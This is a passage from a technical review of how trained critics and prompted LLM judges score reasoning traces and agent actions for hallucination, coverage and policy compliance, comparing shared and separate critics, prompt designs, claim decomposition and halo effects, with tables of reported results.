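| | Potential | 25.3 | 27.2 |
| | Product | 63.0 | 65.5 |
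| MATH500, solutions by Mistral-7B | Correctness | 47.2 | 50.6 |
| | Potential | 47.2 | 50.4 |
| | Product | 49.8 | 52.6 |
| MATH500, solutions by DeepSeekMath-7B | Product | 60.2 | 62.2 |
| MATH500, solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Product | 82.4 | 82.4 |

The shared model had half the parameters and did at least as well in every row. The advantage disappeared on solutions from Qwen2.5-Math, the strongest of the three solvers, where taking the most common answer would have been better and was right 84.0% of the time. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the training solutions, which came from much older models.

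The shared model and the separate critics also differ in their training data. The correctness critic was trained on PRM800K, while the shared model was trained on that critic's scores for a different set of solutions. A model can outperform its teacher just by training on new material. Wu and colleagues also trained a model with a single output to predict the product directly, and it scored 64.4% on ProcessBench. That is 1.4 points above the separate models, so having two outputs accounts for the remaining 1.1 points of the shared model's 2.5-point gain. To isolate the effect of sharing, Wu and colleagues would need to retrain the two separate critics on the same scores as the shared model.

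Correctness and potential scores are also closely related, with a correlation of 0.81 on solutions by Mistral-7B, so sharing a model had a good chance of helping. A hallucination score and a coverage score may be much less closely related.

### Five outputs for an agent's actions

Miao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Virtual Agent Learning and Reasoning*, present Similar, a critic with five outputs. It scores the actions of agents that operate websites, phones and desktop computers, so the results don't apply directly to reasoning traces. The first three outputs learn from labels that a program computes by simulating how the task could continue, and the other two from labels by GPT-4o:

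- Helpfulness: how much the action contributes to finishing the task.
- Odds of success: the share of simulated continuations that succeed.
- Efficiency: how far the action shortens the remaining work.
- Task relevance: whether the action relates to the instruction.
- Coherence: whether it follows sensibly from the previous action.

One layer predicts all five values. Miao and colleagues then freeze the model and train a small network to weight each value in the total according to the task.

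They tested the outputs by using different subsets to guide an agent's choice of actions on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites. The agent completed 20.6% of tasks without the critic, 22.5% with only task relevance and coherence, 26.1% with only helpfulness, 35.9% with the three simulation-based outputs and 38.2% with all five. The extra outputs were useful, but most of the improvement came from the three that measure progress towards the goal, which is close to what a general score measures. The main experiments include no separately trained critics for the five qualities.

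### Freezing the shared model

A developer can rule out conflicts between aspects by not training the shared part of the model. Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) did this in *IntelliAsk* with IntelliReward, a critic that scores the questions peer reviewers ask about research papers. They left gpt-oss-20b unchanged and added three trained output modules. The critic gives each question a yes or no for effort, evidence and grounding (whether the question refers to the paper's actual content).

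When the main model is frozen, the three losses share no trainable parameters, so training on their sum gives each module the same gradient as training it alone. Such a critic is effectively three separate critics that share one pass over the text, and training on one aspect can neither help nor hurt the others.

Sharma and colleagues trained the modules on expert ratings from a set of 572 questions and compared two designs. The figures are average accuracy over the three aspects:

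| Output module | Main model frozen | Main model trained too |
|---|---|---|
| Simple layers | 65% | 67% |
| Small transformer | 72% | 73% |

A small transformer, the type of network used in language models, can do more processing of its own than a simple layer. Using one instead of a simple layer raised the score by six or seven points, while training the main model raised it by only one or two. With so few questions, a one-point difference could be chance. The version with the main model frozen trained in under 30 minutes on one graphics card, and its output modules take up 300 MB of memory.

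GPT-5, prompted as a judge without examples, averaged 53% on the same test. The three aspects follow a rubric that the experts learned to apply, so the gap may reflect knowledge of the rubric more than skill at judging questions.

### One critic that names or explains the error

Some critics report several things about an error in writing instead of returning several scores. ToolCritic, which Hamad, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ToolCritic*, built on Llama 3.1 8B, reads a conversation between a customer and an assistant, including the assistant's tool calls. It either reports no error or picks one of eight categories and explains what went wrong:

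- calling the wrong tool
- calling a tool before the customer has given the necessary details
- wrong required inputs
- wrong, missing or extra optional inputs
- claiming to have used a tool without doing so
- delaying a call when all the details are available
- inventing information that should have come from a tool
- contradicting a tool's result

ToolCritic reports only the main error, whereas eight separate outputs could each report an error at once. In the refund case, it could report that the 4-hour claim contradicts the flight lookup, but not also that the agent forgot the connecting flight. It also has no category for that second error.

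For the training data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet inserted 300 errors of each type into correct conversations, and Hamad and colleagues added an equal number of unaltered ones. On held-out conversations of the same kind, ToolCritic had a recall of about 90% and a precision of about 80%. They also used it to correct real assistants, but only on tasks with tools from its training set, because they did not design it for unfamiliar tools. Claude 3 Sonnet, an old model, made all the right tool calls in 14.2% of conversations on its own. That rose to 20.0% when it received only the type of error from ToolCritic, and to 27.9% when it also received the explanation. The explanation therefore added more than the error type did, perhaps because a label like "wrong required inputs" doesn't identify which input to change.

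CRITIC-R1 fills in a fixed form. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CRITIC-R1*, trained it to check traces in which a search agent reasons, retrieves documents and answers a question. The form has four fields:

- Verdict: correct, incorrect or unsure.
- Location: the reasoning, a particular document or the final answer.
- Analysis: why the trace fails.
- Fix: what the agent should do about it.

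PathFinder-PRM identifies the type of error before it judges the step, but CRITIC-R1 starts with the verdict. In the second stage of its reinforcement learning, CRITIC-R1 earns a reward for the other three fields only if the verdict is right, so a plausible explanation of an error that doesn't exist earns no reward.

The verdict rewards also discourage false alarms. When the trace is sound, the critic earns 0.7 for passing it and loses 1.0 for flagging it. When the trace is flawed, it earns 0.5 for flagging it and loses 0.3 for passing it. If p is the probability of an error, flagging pays better than passing only when

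0.5p − 1.0(1 − p) > −0.3p + 0.7(1 − p)

which means that p must exceed 0.68. As one would expect, training made the critic much more reluctant to object. Across five sets of questions, false alarms fell from 12.9% to 4.6% on average, but recall fell from 33.1% to 17.7%. The finished critic misses more than four out of five errors.

Even so, the agent's accuracy rose by an average of 3.0 points over the five sets, probably because a false alarm can make the agent abandon a right answer. The three diagnostic fields contributed to this. On the Natural Questions set, the agent answered 51.6% of questions correctly without a critic, 53.3% with a critic trained only on the first stage's rewards, and 57.5% with the full version. Xiao and colleagues did not compare the form with four separate models, which would be hard because a fix depends on the location and the analysis.

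### Cost, memory and accuracy

Sharing one model among several critics saves memory. At two bytes per parameter, a critic with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB, so three separate critics need 48 GB, while a shared model with three small output layers needs little more than 16 GB. Separate critics can get most of the same saving if they are adapters on one base model, like the six that Zangooei and colleagues trained. Adapters also let a developer replace one critic when a policy changes, whereas retraining a shared model for the new policy could alter its hallucination score as well.

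Adapters save less computation than a fully shared model, which reads the trace only once. Each adapter changes how the model processes the text, so the model has to read the trace again for each one. Suppose the trace has 2,000 words, the evidence 3,000, the rulebook 5,000 and the list of requests 200. A shared model reads all 10,200 words once. Three specialists that each read only what they need would read 5,000 for hallucination, 10,000 for policy and 2,200 for coverage, or 17,200 in total. The shared model therefore reads about 40% less. The saving would be two-thirds if every specialist had to read everything. PathFinder-PRM loses some of this saving by making two passes, and ToolCritic and CRITIC-R1 also take time to write out their findings. Training a shared model may not take less work either, as Wu and colleagues had to train both separate critics before they could train the shared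 one.

Only DuaShepherd and FG-PRM compare the accuracy of a shared model with that of separate ones, and their opposite results may be due to differences in their labels. DuaShepherd's two outputs are closely related, and every reasoning step had a training score for each. FG-PRM's outputs had to detect different types of error, each absent from most steps. Hallucination, coverage and policy compliance seem closer to FG-PRM's case, particularly if violations are rare. A team could start with a shared model, then train a separate critic for the rarest aspect on the same traces and compare the two models' recall on that aspect at the same false-positive rate. If the separate critic finds clearly more errors, the shared model probably hasn't learned that aspect well.

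## Does a judge find more errors when asked about one aspect at a time?

A judge finds far more omissions when its prompt explains what an omission is. But putting each aspect in a separate call costs more, and in the largest comparison it usually made little difference to accuracy.

Prompted judges are useful here because they have had no special training. A coverage critic differs from a general judge in two ways: it looks for one kind of error, and it has learned from labelled examples. A judge whose prompt asks about coverage shares only the first of these, so we can split the critic's advantage in two:

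critic − general judge = (coverage judge − general judge) + (critic − coverage judge)

Each term is a recall measured at the same false-positive rate. The first bracket is the effect of naming the aspect, and the second is the effect of training. If a general judge finds 31% of omissions, a coverage judge 79% and a trained critic 85%, the critic leads the general judge by 54 points. Training contributed only 6 of those points, which may not justify labelling thousands of traces. There is stronger evidence that training helped the six adapters built by Zangooei and colleagues, because they beat a frontier judge that also assessed one criterion per call.

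### Telling the judge what to look for

The first two figures in that example are real. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in reasoning traces about everyday moral situations. Each trace explains a verdict on a scene, which the judge sees as an image with a short description. The team started from traces that a model and human annotators had checked for errors, and made one of three changes:

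- Omission: delete a sentence that the verdict depends on and smooth over the gap.
- Contradiction: rewrite a sentence so that it conflicts with an earlier one.
- Hallucination: add a plausible detail that neither the image nor the description supports.

The judge was then tested with three prompts. The first was generic and asked only whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The second defined the three error types and asked which, if any, was present. The third also told the judge to check whether the trace left out a premise that the verdict depended on.

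| Prompt | Omissions found | Contradictions found | Hallucinations found | Sound traces flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 31% | 75% | 82% | 20% |
| Defines the error types | 79% | 98% | 99% | 20% |
| Aimed at omissions | 90% | 82% | 80% | 50% |

With the generic prompt, the judge flagged traces with an omission only slightly more often than sound ones. The prompt's wording may partly explain this, because a trace can skip a premise without stating anything false or drawing an invalid conclusion. A judge could notice the gap and still answer that there is no "factual or logical error". Defining the error types raised recall on omissions by 48 points without adding false alarms. Recall on the other two error types also rose, by 23 points for contradictions and 17 for hallucinations, although Park and colleagues describe them as largely insensitive to the prompt.

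The best of these prompts asked about all three error types in one call. Focusing on omissions found 11 more of them per 100 but flagged 30 more sound traces per 100, and the judge missed more contradictions and hallucinations. A judge that simply flagged more traces of every kind would also find more omissions. Signal detection theory has a measure that allows for this:

d′ = z(recall) − z(false-positive rate)

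The function z converts a percentage into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. A judge that flags flawed and sound traces equally often has a d′ of 0. If the judge's internal scores for sound and flawed traces follow normal curves of equal width, changing its threshold changes both rates but not d′.

For omissions, d′ is 0.35 with the generic prompt, 1.65 with the definitions and 1.28 with the prompt aimed at omissions. By this measure, the narrower prompt made the judge more inclined to flag traces but slightly worse than the definitions did at telling flawed traces from sound ones. A judge with a d′ of 1.65 that wrongly flagged half of the sound traces would find about 95% of the omissions, compared with the 90% that the judge found with the narrower prompt.

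People have similar trouble with omissions. In the same study, 800 participants each answered the generic question about one trace. They found 39% of omissions, 69% of contradictions and 66% of hallucinations, and wrongly flagged 16% of sound traces. Six vision-language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, found between 30% and 68% of omissions. All six have since been superseded, but the difficulty doesn't seem specific to one model or to models in general.

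These omissions are missing premises, which are closer to what Lee and Hockenmaier call incoherence than to a forgotten customer request. The judge also had to infer what the trace should have contained. In the refund case, the judge could have a list of the customer's requests, and checking the trace against it may be easier than spotting an unstated premise.

It is also unclear how common such omissions are in ordinary use. When GPT-5.2 labelled traces from the six models, omissions were the most common error. But it judged only 23% of its own traces flawed, and the prompt with the definitions had flagged 20% of sound traces in the test above. Some of the apparent errors could therefore be false alarms, although human annotators agreed with 92% of the labels they checked.

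### Checking an answer's claims misses what it leaves out

Many fact-checking judges split an answer into separate claims and check them one by one. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested whether this helps when a judge has to compare an answer with a reference. The judge labels the answer as supported, partially supported or unsupported. An accurate answer that leaves out part of the reference counts as partially supported. All four designs use a single call:

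- Split the answer: list its claims and check each against the reference.
- Use a rubric: read the answer as a whole for correctness, completeness and unsupported detail.
- Split the reference: list its claims and check whether the answer includes each one.
- Split both: make both lists and check both ways.

The clearest test uses ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions whose full answers have to cover several interpretations. For each of 200 questions, Zhang paired a complete answer, copied word for word from the reference, with an incomplete one that covered only the first half of the interpretations. The table shows the share of incomplete answers that the judges recognised as incomplete.

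| Design | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the answer | 55.5% | 16.0% | 12.5% |
| Use a rubric | 70.0% | 46.5% | 45.5% |
| Split both | 80.0% | 61.0% | 52.0% |
| Split the reference | 95.0% | 87.0% | 74.5% |

Across complete and incomplete answers, the rubric scored 7.25 to 15.5 points higher than splitting the answer. That range includes Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Zhang ran only with those two designs. False alarms don't explain the gap, because every design accepted at least 94% of the complete answers. But those answers were exact copies of the reference, which a judge can easily accept, so the test is weak evidence about false alarms on ordinary answers.

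Splitting the answer into claims does not catch omissions because it measures the share of those claims that the reference supports (precision), not how much of the reference the answer covers.

Suppose the airline tells the customer that the flight was 2 hours 10 minutes late and that refunds start at 3 hours. Both claims are accurate, so precision is 2/2. If the reference also includes what happened to the connecting flight, coverage is 2/3. A judge that lists the reply's claims gets two correct items, and nothing in that list prompts it to check for the connecting flight. If it lists the reference's claims instead, it has to decide whether the reply contains each of the three.

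The rubric mentioned completeness but the main prompt for splitting the answer did not, which weakens the comparison. Zhang therefore tested another splitting prompt that asked the judge to check "factual accuracy and completeness". On 50 ASQA examples, Opus 4.6 still scored only 78% with this prompt, against 88% to 94% with three versions of the rubric. In the study of perturbed traces, naming omissions was enough to raise recall sharply. Here the instruction to check completeness made no difference, and the judge still worked from a list of the answer's own claims. Changing how much the judge could write didn't close the gap either.

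Splitting the answer does work when the errors are false statements. In TruthfulQA, the incorrect answers are common misconceptions that contradict the reference. Sonnet 4.6 labelled 97.5% of answers correctly when it split them and 94.5% when it used the rubric. Gemini Flash Lite improved by a similar amount, while the other two judges hardly changed.

A hallucination judge should therefore go through the claims in the trace, while a coverage judge should go through the customer's requests. The same reasoning suggests that a policy judge should go through the rulebook. If the airline's agent skips the identity check, no claim or action in the trace corresponds to the check, but the rulebook has a line that requires it. Zhang tested answers to factual questions, so this approach is untested on policies and reasoning traces.

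### Asking about accuracy and coverage separately

The last two rows of the ASQA table are the most direct evidence for asking about one aspect at a time. In both designs the judge lists the claims in the reference, but in one it also has to list and check the claims in the answer. Recall was lower with the extra task, by 15 points for Opus 4.6, 26 for GPT-4.1 and 22.5 for Gemini Flash Lite.

Perhaps the judges checked coverage less carefully when they had more to do. Or they may have found the omissions but, having to give one verdict, let a long list of supported claims outweigh them. Scoring omissions and supported claims separately would show which explanation is right.

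Splitting only the reference leaves unsupported claims unchecked, so a team that wants to check both aspects has to make a second call that splits the answer. Based on average token counts on ASQA, the two calls together would use 41% to 43% more tokens than a single call that splits both the reference and the answer.

Finding more omissions is only useful if those omissions matter. Zhang also labelled 60 of the answers by hand, and accepted nine incomplete ASQA answers as fully supported. One of them gave the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment but not the date Congress passed it. With these labels, the ranking reversed for all three judges. Splitting the answer came first and splitting the reference last, although the gap was only three or four answers out of 60.

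In another test, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each wrote answers to 50 ASQA questions. The judges that split the reference accepted only 16% to 38% of these answers as complete. Some of the rejected answers were incomplete, but a judge that rejects most answers gives a reviewer little help in deciding which to read.

One remedy is to decide in advance how much each omission matters. *Judge Like Human Examiners* (2026) describes a judge that breaks the reference into scoring points and weights them by importance. For the airline, the connecting flight could have a weight of 3 and a polite closing line a weight of 1. On these two points, a reply that omitted only the flight would score 1/4, and one that omitted only the closing line 3/4.

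Another design lists omissions alongside claims. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) has a judge split a legal answer into assertions, label each one, and, in the same prompt, add any critical information the answer should have contained as an extra item marked "missing". The missing items count as false negatives, so the method can report precision and recall separately and give omissions more weight when they matter most. The reference answer is optional. Without one, the judge lists an omission only if it works out from the document and the question that something is absent.

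A third method, DeCE (decomposed criteria-based evaluation), uses separate workflows for precision and recall. In *Thomson*, a report on a language model for legal and tax work, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) give its correlation with legal experts' scores as 0.78, compared with 0.35 for a judge that scores the answer directly. DeCE also gives the judge more detailed criteria, which could account for much of the difference. Correlation with overall scores also doesn't measure how many omissions the recall workflow found.

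### One criterion per call, or the whole rubric at once

A judge can see a whole rubric in one call and still give a separate verdict on each criterion. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared this approach with making one call per criterion. The judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, all from their makers' faster and cheaper ranges. They rated essays, dialogues, chemistry answers and other texts on criteria that human raters had already scored, 5,003 verdicts in all.

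Some researchers recommend separate calls because of halo effects, where the verdict on one criterion influences the next. In practice, the separate calls rarely helped. With three judges and nine sets of texts, there were 27 comparisons:

| Result | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| The two methods were within 5 points of each other | 16 |
| Inconclusive | 7 |
| The whole rubric was more accurate | 2 |
| Separate calls were more accurate | 2 |

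Both wins for the whole rubric came on essays by language learners, where it raised Luna's accuracy by 5.9 points and Gemini's by 6.1. Separate calls raised Luna's accuracy by 5.3 points on long answers to everyday questions and Gemini's by 4.5 points on assistant replies. With 27 comparisons, a few differences will appear by chance, and only the two essay results remained significant after the main correction for this. But accuracy on the essays was very low. Luna matched the human grade in 14% of cases with separate calls and 20% with the whole rubric, partly because it graded more harshly than the raters.

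Two of the nine sets had only yes-or-no criteria, which makes them the most relevant to finding errors. RiceChem's criteria are close to a coverage check, since they test whether a chemistry answer contains a particular point, while HealthBench's check whether a chatbot responds to a health question as it should. The difference was within 5 points in all six comparisons on these sets. However, the judges assessed answers rather than reasoning traces, and the study reports accuracy rather than recall on errors, so the result could be different for a rare type of error.

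Separate calls changed more individual verdicts than these averages suggest. Luna gave a different verdict on 24.3% of items, Gemini on 11.6% and DeepSeek on 22.6%. Much of this was ordinary variation between runs. When Rao and Callison-Burch repeated the whole-rubric calls on a sample of the texts, 13.8% of Luna's verdicts changed, 7.4% of Gemini's and 12.1% of DeepSeek's.

The separate calls cost 1.82 times as much for Luna, 1.79 times for Gemini and 1.23 times for DeepSeek. They required almost five times as many requests, but most of the cost comes from the judge's output, which includes an explanation for every criterion either way.

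These results seem to conflict with the ASQA test, where checking two things in one call reduced recall. But the ASQA judges had to combine everything into one verdict, while the rubric judges gave one verdict per criterion. Keeping the verdicts separate may matter more than keeping the calls separate. If so, a team could define hallucination, coverage and policy compliance in one prompt and require a verdict on each, which would cost much less than three calls.

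The choice of criteria can matter more than the number of calls. *SCAN: Structured Capability Assessment and Navigation for LLMs* (unrelated to the earlier *SCAN* paper on step labels) tested several ways of scoring answers with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge. Accuracy was 56.9% with a single score and 61.3% with separate metrics. It rose to 64.7% when the metrics were drawn from a comparison of different models' answers, and to 69.6% when the judge also compared each answer with a baseline. Splitting the score therefore contributed about a third of the total gain. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), cites a similar finding for code, where rubrics written for a particular question far outperformed generic ones.

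### Trained models that read the same rubric

General models trained to give verdicts are also an alternative to specialised critics. Rao and Callison-Burch tested two of these "decision models", Jev from TypeSafe and Decider from Perplexity. Each takes a text and a list of written criteria, then returns probabilities over the permitted answers without writing an explanation. Users can change the criteria without retraining the model, so the same model can check for hallucinations or for compliance with a new refund policy.

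When the prompted judges saw one criterion per call, Jev was significantly more accurate than they were in 4 of 27 comparisons and significantly less accurate in 4. Decider was significantly more accurate in 8 and significantly less accurate in 5. The remaining comparisons showed no clear difference. When the judges saw the whole rubric, neither Jev nor Decider was significantly less accurate in more than 6 comparisons. Across both methods, the prompted judges cost 16 to 325 times as much as Jev and 18 to 357 times as much as Decider.

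Decider's results on HelpSteer2, the set of assistant replies, are hard to interpret because its training data included labels from that set. On the learner essays, however, it matched the human grade in 47% of cases, compared with 30% for the best prompted judge. Rao and Callison-Burch don't have an explanation for this.

If a specialised critic's only advantage over an expensive judge is its lower price, a cheap decision model may save as much. To be worth using, the critic would have to find more errors than a decision model with the same aspect written into its criteria. Nobody has yet compared the two on hallucination, coverage and policy compliance in reasoning traces.

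### What extra votes add

Multi-agent verification has many prompted verifiers approve or reject each candidate answer, then picks the candidate with the most approvals. The verifiers can be different models, or copies of one model with prompts about different aspects. Voting helps only if the verifiers make different mistakes.

Repeating the same question doesn't achieve this. Park and colleagues ran a judge five times on each of 50 traces per error type. It correctly identified the contradictions in every call and the hallucinations in 95.6% of calls, but the omissions in only 28.4%. If the five calls had been independent, the chance of finding a given omission at least once would have been

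1 − (1 − 0.284)⁵ ≈ 81%

Across all its attempts, the judge found only 42% of the omissions. It missed the rest every time, so a majority vote could not have found more than 42%. In the prompt comparison, a single call that defined the error types found 79%.

Using different models doesn't solve the problem either. Rao and Callison-Burch combined their three judges by taking the middle verdict, and also tried adding a decision model to the panel. Neither kind of panel was significantly more accurate than its best single model. To see why, they looked at Jev's 12 most confident wrong verdicts from each of seven sets of texts, 84 in all. The three prompted judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of cases, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. For Decider's most confident errors, they did so in 86.5% of cases, compared with an expected 48%. More reasoning effort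 and more expensive models made little difference to the 96.0% figure.

Some of these shared errors may be disputed labels, since the human raters had often disagreed about the same items. Others may come from conventions that the raters followed but that weren't in the criteria. In those cases, describing the criterion more clearly might help more than adding another vote.

Verifiers for different aspects, such as coverage and hallucination, are more likely to make different mistakes because they look for different things. As with trained critics, a fair test would give both sides the same number of calls, comparing one call to each of six single-aspect verifiers with six calls to one judge whose prompt defines all six aspects.

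## Do scores for different aspects carry different information?

Separate critics are only useful if their scores differ. If a trace with a low score for hallucination nearly always has low scores for coverage and policy compliance too, three critics provide little more information than one. This is usually checked with the correlation r between two scores. Its square is the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line prediction from the other would explain. At r = 0.95 that share is 90%, so the second score adds little. At r = 0.5 it is 25%, although some of the remaining 75% may be noise.

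The available evidence suggests that factual grounding and logical quality vary separately in reasoning traces. That evidence doesn't address policy compliance or coverage.

### Three reasons why scores move together

The qualities themselves may be correlated. A careless agent is more likely both to invent a delay and to forget a connecting flight. One error can also cause another, as when the false delay in the refund trace led directly to the forbidden refund. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025), a paper on reward models with several outputs, assumes such a correlation in its theory, on the grounds that better answers tend to be better in several ways at once.

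Alternatively, one impression of the trace may influence every score. This is the halo effect, and Rao and Callison-Burch cite studies of it in human raters going back to 1920. A judge that detects the invented delay might also give the trace a low score for coverage, even if the agent dealt with every request.

Scorers may also share blind spots. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven judges from different vendors on small changes in a text's meaning. All seven responded less when a claim was stated with more certainty than when its scope was broadened. If "the flight was probably late" became "the flight was late", several critics could miss that the added certainty was unsupported.

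To separate these causes, write each score as the true quality plus an error, x = t + e. The covariance of two scores, which is their correlation before scaling, then has four parts:

Cov(x₁, x₂) = Cov(t₁, t₂) + Cov(t₁, e₂) + Cov(e₁, t₂) + Cov(e₁, e₂)

The first part comes from true qualities that are correlated, so better critics would not remove it. Halo adds to the two middle parts, because the true quality on one aspect affects the error on the other. Shared blind spots add to the last part, as does any halo from an irrelevant feature, such as a polished style. The scores alone are not enough to separate the parts, because t is unknown without reliable labels for each aspect.

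### Four scores that behave like two

The most direct evidence on reasoning traces comes from Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*. Nine open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters solved problems from six benchmarks in mathematics, science and common sense. GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, scored their traces from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Three of these, factuality, coherence and utility, come from Lee and Hockenmaier's taxonomy, though here utility also requires correct calculations. The fourth, faithfulness, means the reasoning is consistent, with no unjustified leaps or hidden shortcuts.

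The filtered reasoning score is the rescaled average of the four aspect scores over the 10% of traces in which the model was most confident. The team measured confidence by the probabilities the model gave to the least likely words in each trace. The score can distinguish models with similar accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 88.5 out of 100 with an accuracy of 68.2%, while Phi-4-Reasoning scored 69.7 with an accuracy of 68.9%.

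Faithfulness, coherence and utility correlated with one another at 0.90 to 0.98. Factuality correlated with them at only 0.35 to 0.61. Pathak and colleagues also recalculated their main results with one quality left out:

| Qualities in the score | Score gap ÷ accuracy gap | Transfer between benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 7.4 | 0.71 |
| Without faithfulness | 7.5 | 0.71 |
| Without coherence | 6.6 | 0.62 |
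| Without utility | 6.5 | 0.63 |
| Without factuality | 9.5 | 0.75 |

The middle column gives the average gap in score divided by the average gap in accuracy, for pairs of models whose accuracies are within 3 percentage points of each other. The last column gives the correlation between a model's average score on five benchmarks and its score on the sixth.

Leaving out faithfulness changed almost nothing. Leaving out coherence or utility made more difference than one would expect of near-duplicates, though with only nine models this could be chance. Leaving out factuality raised both figures. Pathak and colleagues point out that grounding errors are rare on mostly arithmetic problems, so factuality blurs differences that the other three qualities agree on. The rise alone doesn't justify dropping factuality, because a measure that is higher when its parts agree will tend to be lower when one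 part adds new information.

Scores for different aspects can also differ within a single trace. Phi-4-Reasoning solved a word problem about howling wolves correctly and then kept repeating itself. The judge gave the trace 5 for factuality and 2 for every other aspect. The reverse can happen on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, when a trace reasons consistently from an invented fact.

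Pathak and colleagues calculated the high correlations across 54 combinations of model and benchmark, not across single traces. If strong models write traces that are both more coherent and more useful than those of weak models, the average scores will correlate even if the two qualities are unrelated within each model's traces. A critic has to judge single traces, where the correlations could be much lower.

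A halo effect could also have raised the correlations. GPT-4o-mini gave all four scores in one call, and the prompt included the right answer, so a wrong final answer might have lowered every score. The definitions also overlap, since leaps in logic count against faithfulness and missing connections count against coherence. But the factuality scores came from the same calls and still differed from the other scores, so a halo effect can't explain everything. Ten human annotators scored 500 of the traces on the same scales, and the correlations among their four scores would be a useful comparison.

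The correlation between two scores also depends on which traces are chosen. Pathak and colleagues compared their combined score with a PRM's score and found a correlation of 0.15 over all the traces, but 0.78 among the traces with the highest confidence. A team that measures this correlation on an easy or heavily filtered sample could wrongly conclude that it needs only one critic.

### Which aspects deserve a critic of their own

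On this evidence, hallucination and logic are worth scoring with separate critics, while a single critic could probably score faithfulness, coherence and utility. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) gives theoretical support for this approach. It derives an upper limit on how often a combined verdict is wrong, and recommends splitting broad criteria into finer ones and then removing those that overlap.

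The case for separate coverage and policy critics is weaker because the benchmark problems had no rulebook and no list of customer requests. Those critics would check the trace against different material, which is a reason to expect different scores, but someone still has to measure the correlation between them.

Other studies also find that qualities of a trace can vary separately. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) compared six measures across seven models. The measures based on final answers correlated fairly strongly with each other, while those based on the traces provided more distinct information. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) found only a weak association between a correct answer and a faithful trace, though it uses "faithful" to mean the trace reflects how the model reached its answer.

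Miao and colleagues gave agents' actions five scores, and every pair of scores correlated at less than 0.47. They call the scores independent, which is too strong, because at a correlation of 0.47 one score still explains 22% of the variation in another. Their labels came partly from simulations and partly from GPT-4o, so a halo effect, in which one overall impression influences every score, was less likely than if a single call had returned all five.

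### Does a judge score the aspect it was asked about?

A judge asked to score relevance may actually be scoring fluency. *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (Li and Chaturvedi, 2026) introduces a test for this called CorrGap. The paper uses summaries, dialogue and stories that people had already rated on several aspects, so its results don't cover reasoning traces.

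Suppose people gave two summaries 2 out of 5 for relevance. One is poor in every other way too, while the other is fluent, coherent and accurate. A judge that really scores relevance should do equally well on both, but one that is swayed by fluency will overrate the second. CorrGap applies this idea to a whole dataset:

1. Choose a target aspect, such as relevance, and group the texts by their human score for it.
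2. For each text, measure how far its percentile on the target is from its average percentile on the other aspects.
3. Within each group, put the half with the larger differences in a "mismatched" set and the rest in a "matched" set.
4. Correlate the judge's scores for the target with the human scores in each set. CorrGap is the difference between the two correlations.

Splitting within each score keeps the distribution of target scores similar in the two sets, which would otherwise make the correlations hard to compare.

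A gap might also appear because mismatched texts are harder to judge. To check that CorrGap measures dependence on other aspects, Li and Chaturvedi applied it to FactScore, which splits a summary into claims and checks each one against the source document, so fluency has little chance to affect the score. With three models, FactScore's gap was 0.050 to 0.059 and not statistically significant. When the same models wrote an analysis of the summary's factual consistency and then scored it, the gap was 0.120 to 0.224 and significant for all three. This is good evidence that CorrGap measures what it is meant to, but it covers only one aspect of one dataset.

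Li and Chaturvedi tested 24 combinations of model and scoring method. All 24 were significantly less accurate on the mismatched texts for at least one aspect, and on news summaries, 22 were significantly less accurate for all four. No significant difference went the other way.

A small gap doesn't always mean a good judge. Llama 3.1 8B in a debate format had the smallest average gap, 0.119, but its scores correlated with human scores at only 0.214, so it had little accuracy to lose. GPT-5.4 Mini had a gap of 0.150 and a much higher correlation of 0.433.

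Li and Chaturvedi then tried several ways to reduce the gap. The table gives averages over the four datasets:

| Method | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One aspect per call | 0.183 | 0.161 | 0.164 |
| One per call, told to ignore the others | 0.186 | 0.163 | 0.161 |
| All aspects in one call | 0.189 | 0.152 | 0.205 |
| DimCheck | 0.164 | 0.142 | 0.139 |

Separate calls clearly helped only Qwen, and telling the judge to ignore the other aspects had almost no effect. DimCheck, the method the paper proposes, takes one aspect at a time, edits the judge's written analysis to remove remarks about the other aspects, and then has the judge score the text again. It reduced the gap by 10% to 15% without much effect on accuracy. The edits changed 56% to 84% of the analyses but only 8% to 10% of the scores. On the news summaries, the edits took about 120 minutes with Llama,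 compared with 20 for the original scoring, though a smaller model trained to make them was much faster.

Part of the remaining gap could come from the human ratings. Li and Chaturvedi found that annotators agreed about equally often on matched and mismatched texts, and took this as a sign that the halo effect had little influence on them. But annotators who shared the same halo bias would also agree with one another.

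A team with reasoning traces could run a more direct test by editing them, as in the three altered versions of the refund trace. Removing the connecting flight should lower the coverage score and leave the hallucination score unchanged. Li and Chaturvedi avoided edited texts because suitable changes are hard to design for aspects such as relevance.

### A halo comparison that changed direction

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) used student essays to test whether LLM judges have a stronger halo effect than people. Twelve judges from four providers scored 977 Portuguese practice essays on five competencies. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and most of the analysis before collecting the data.

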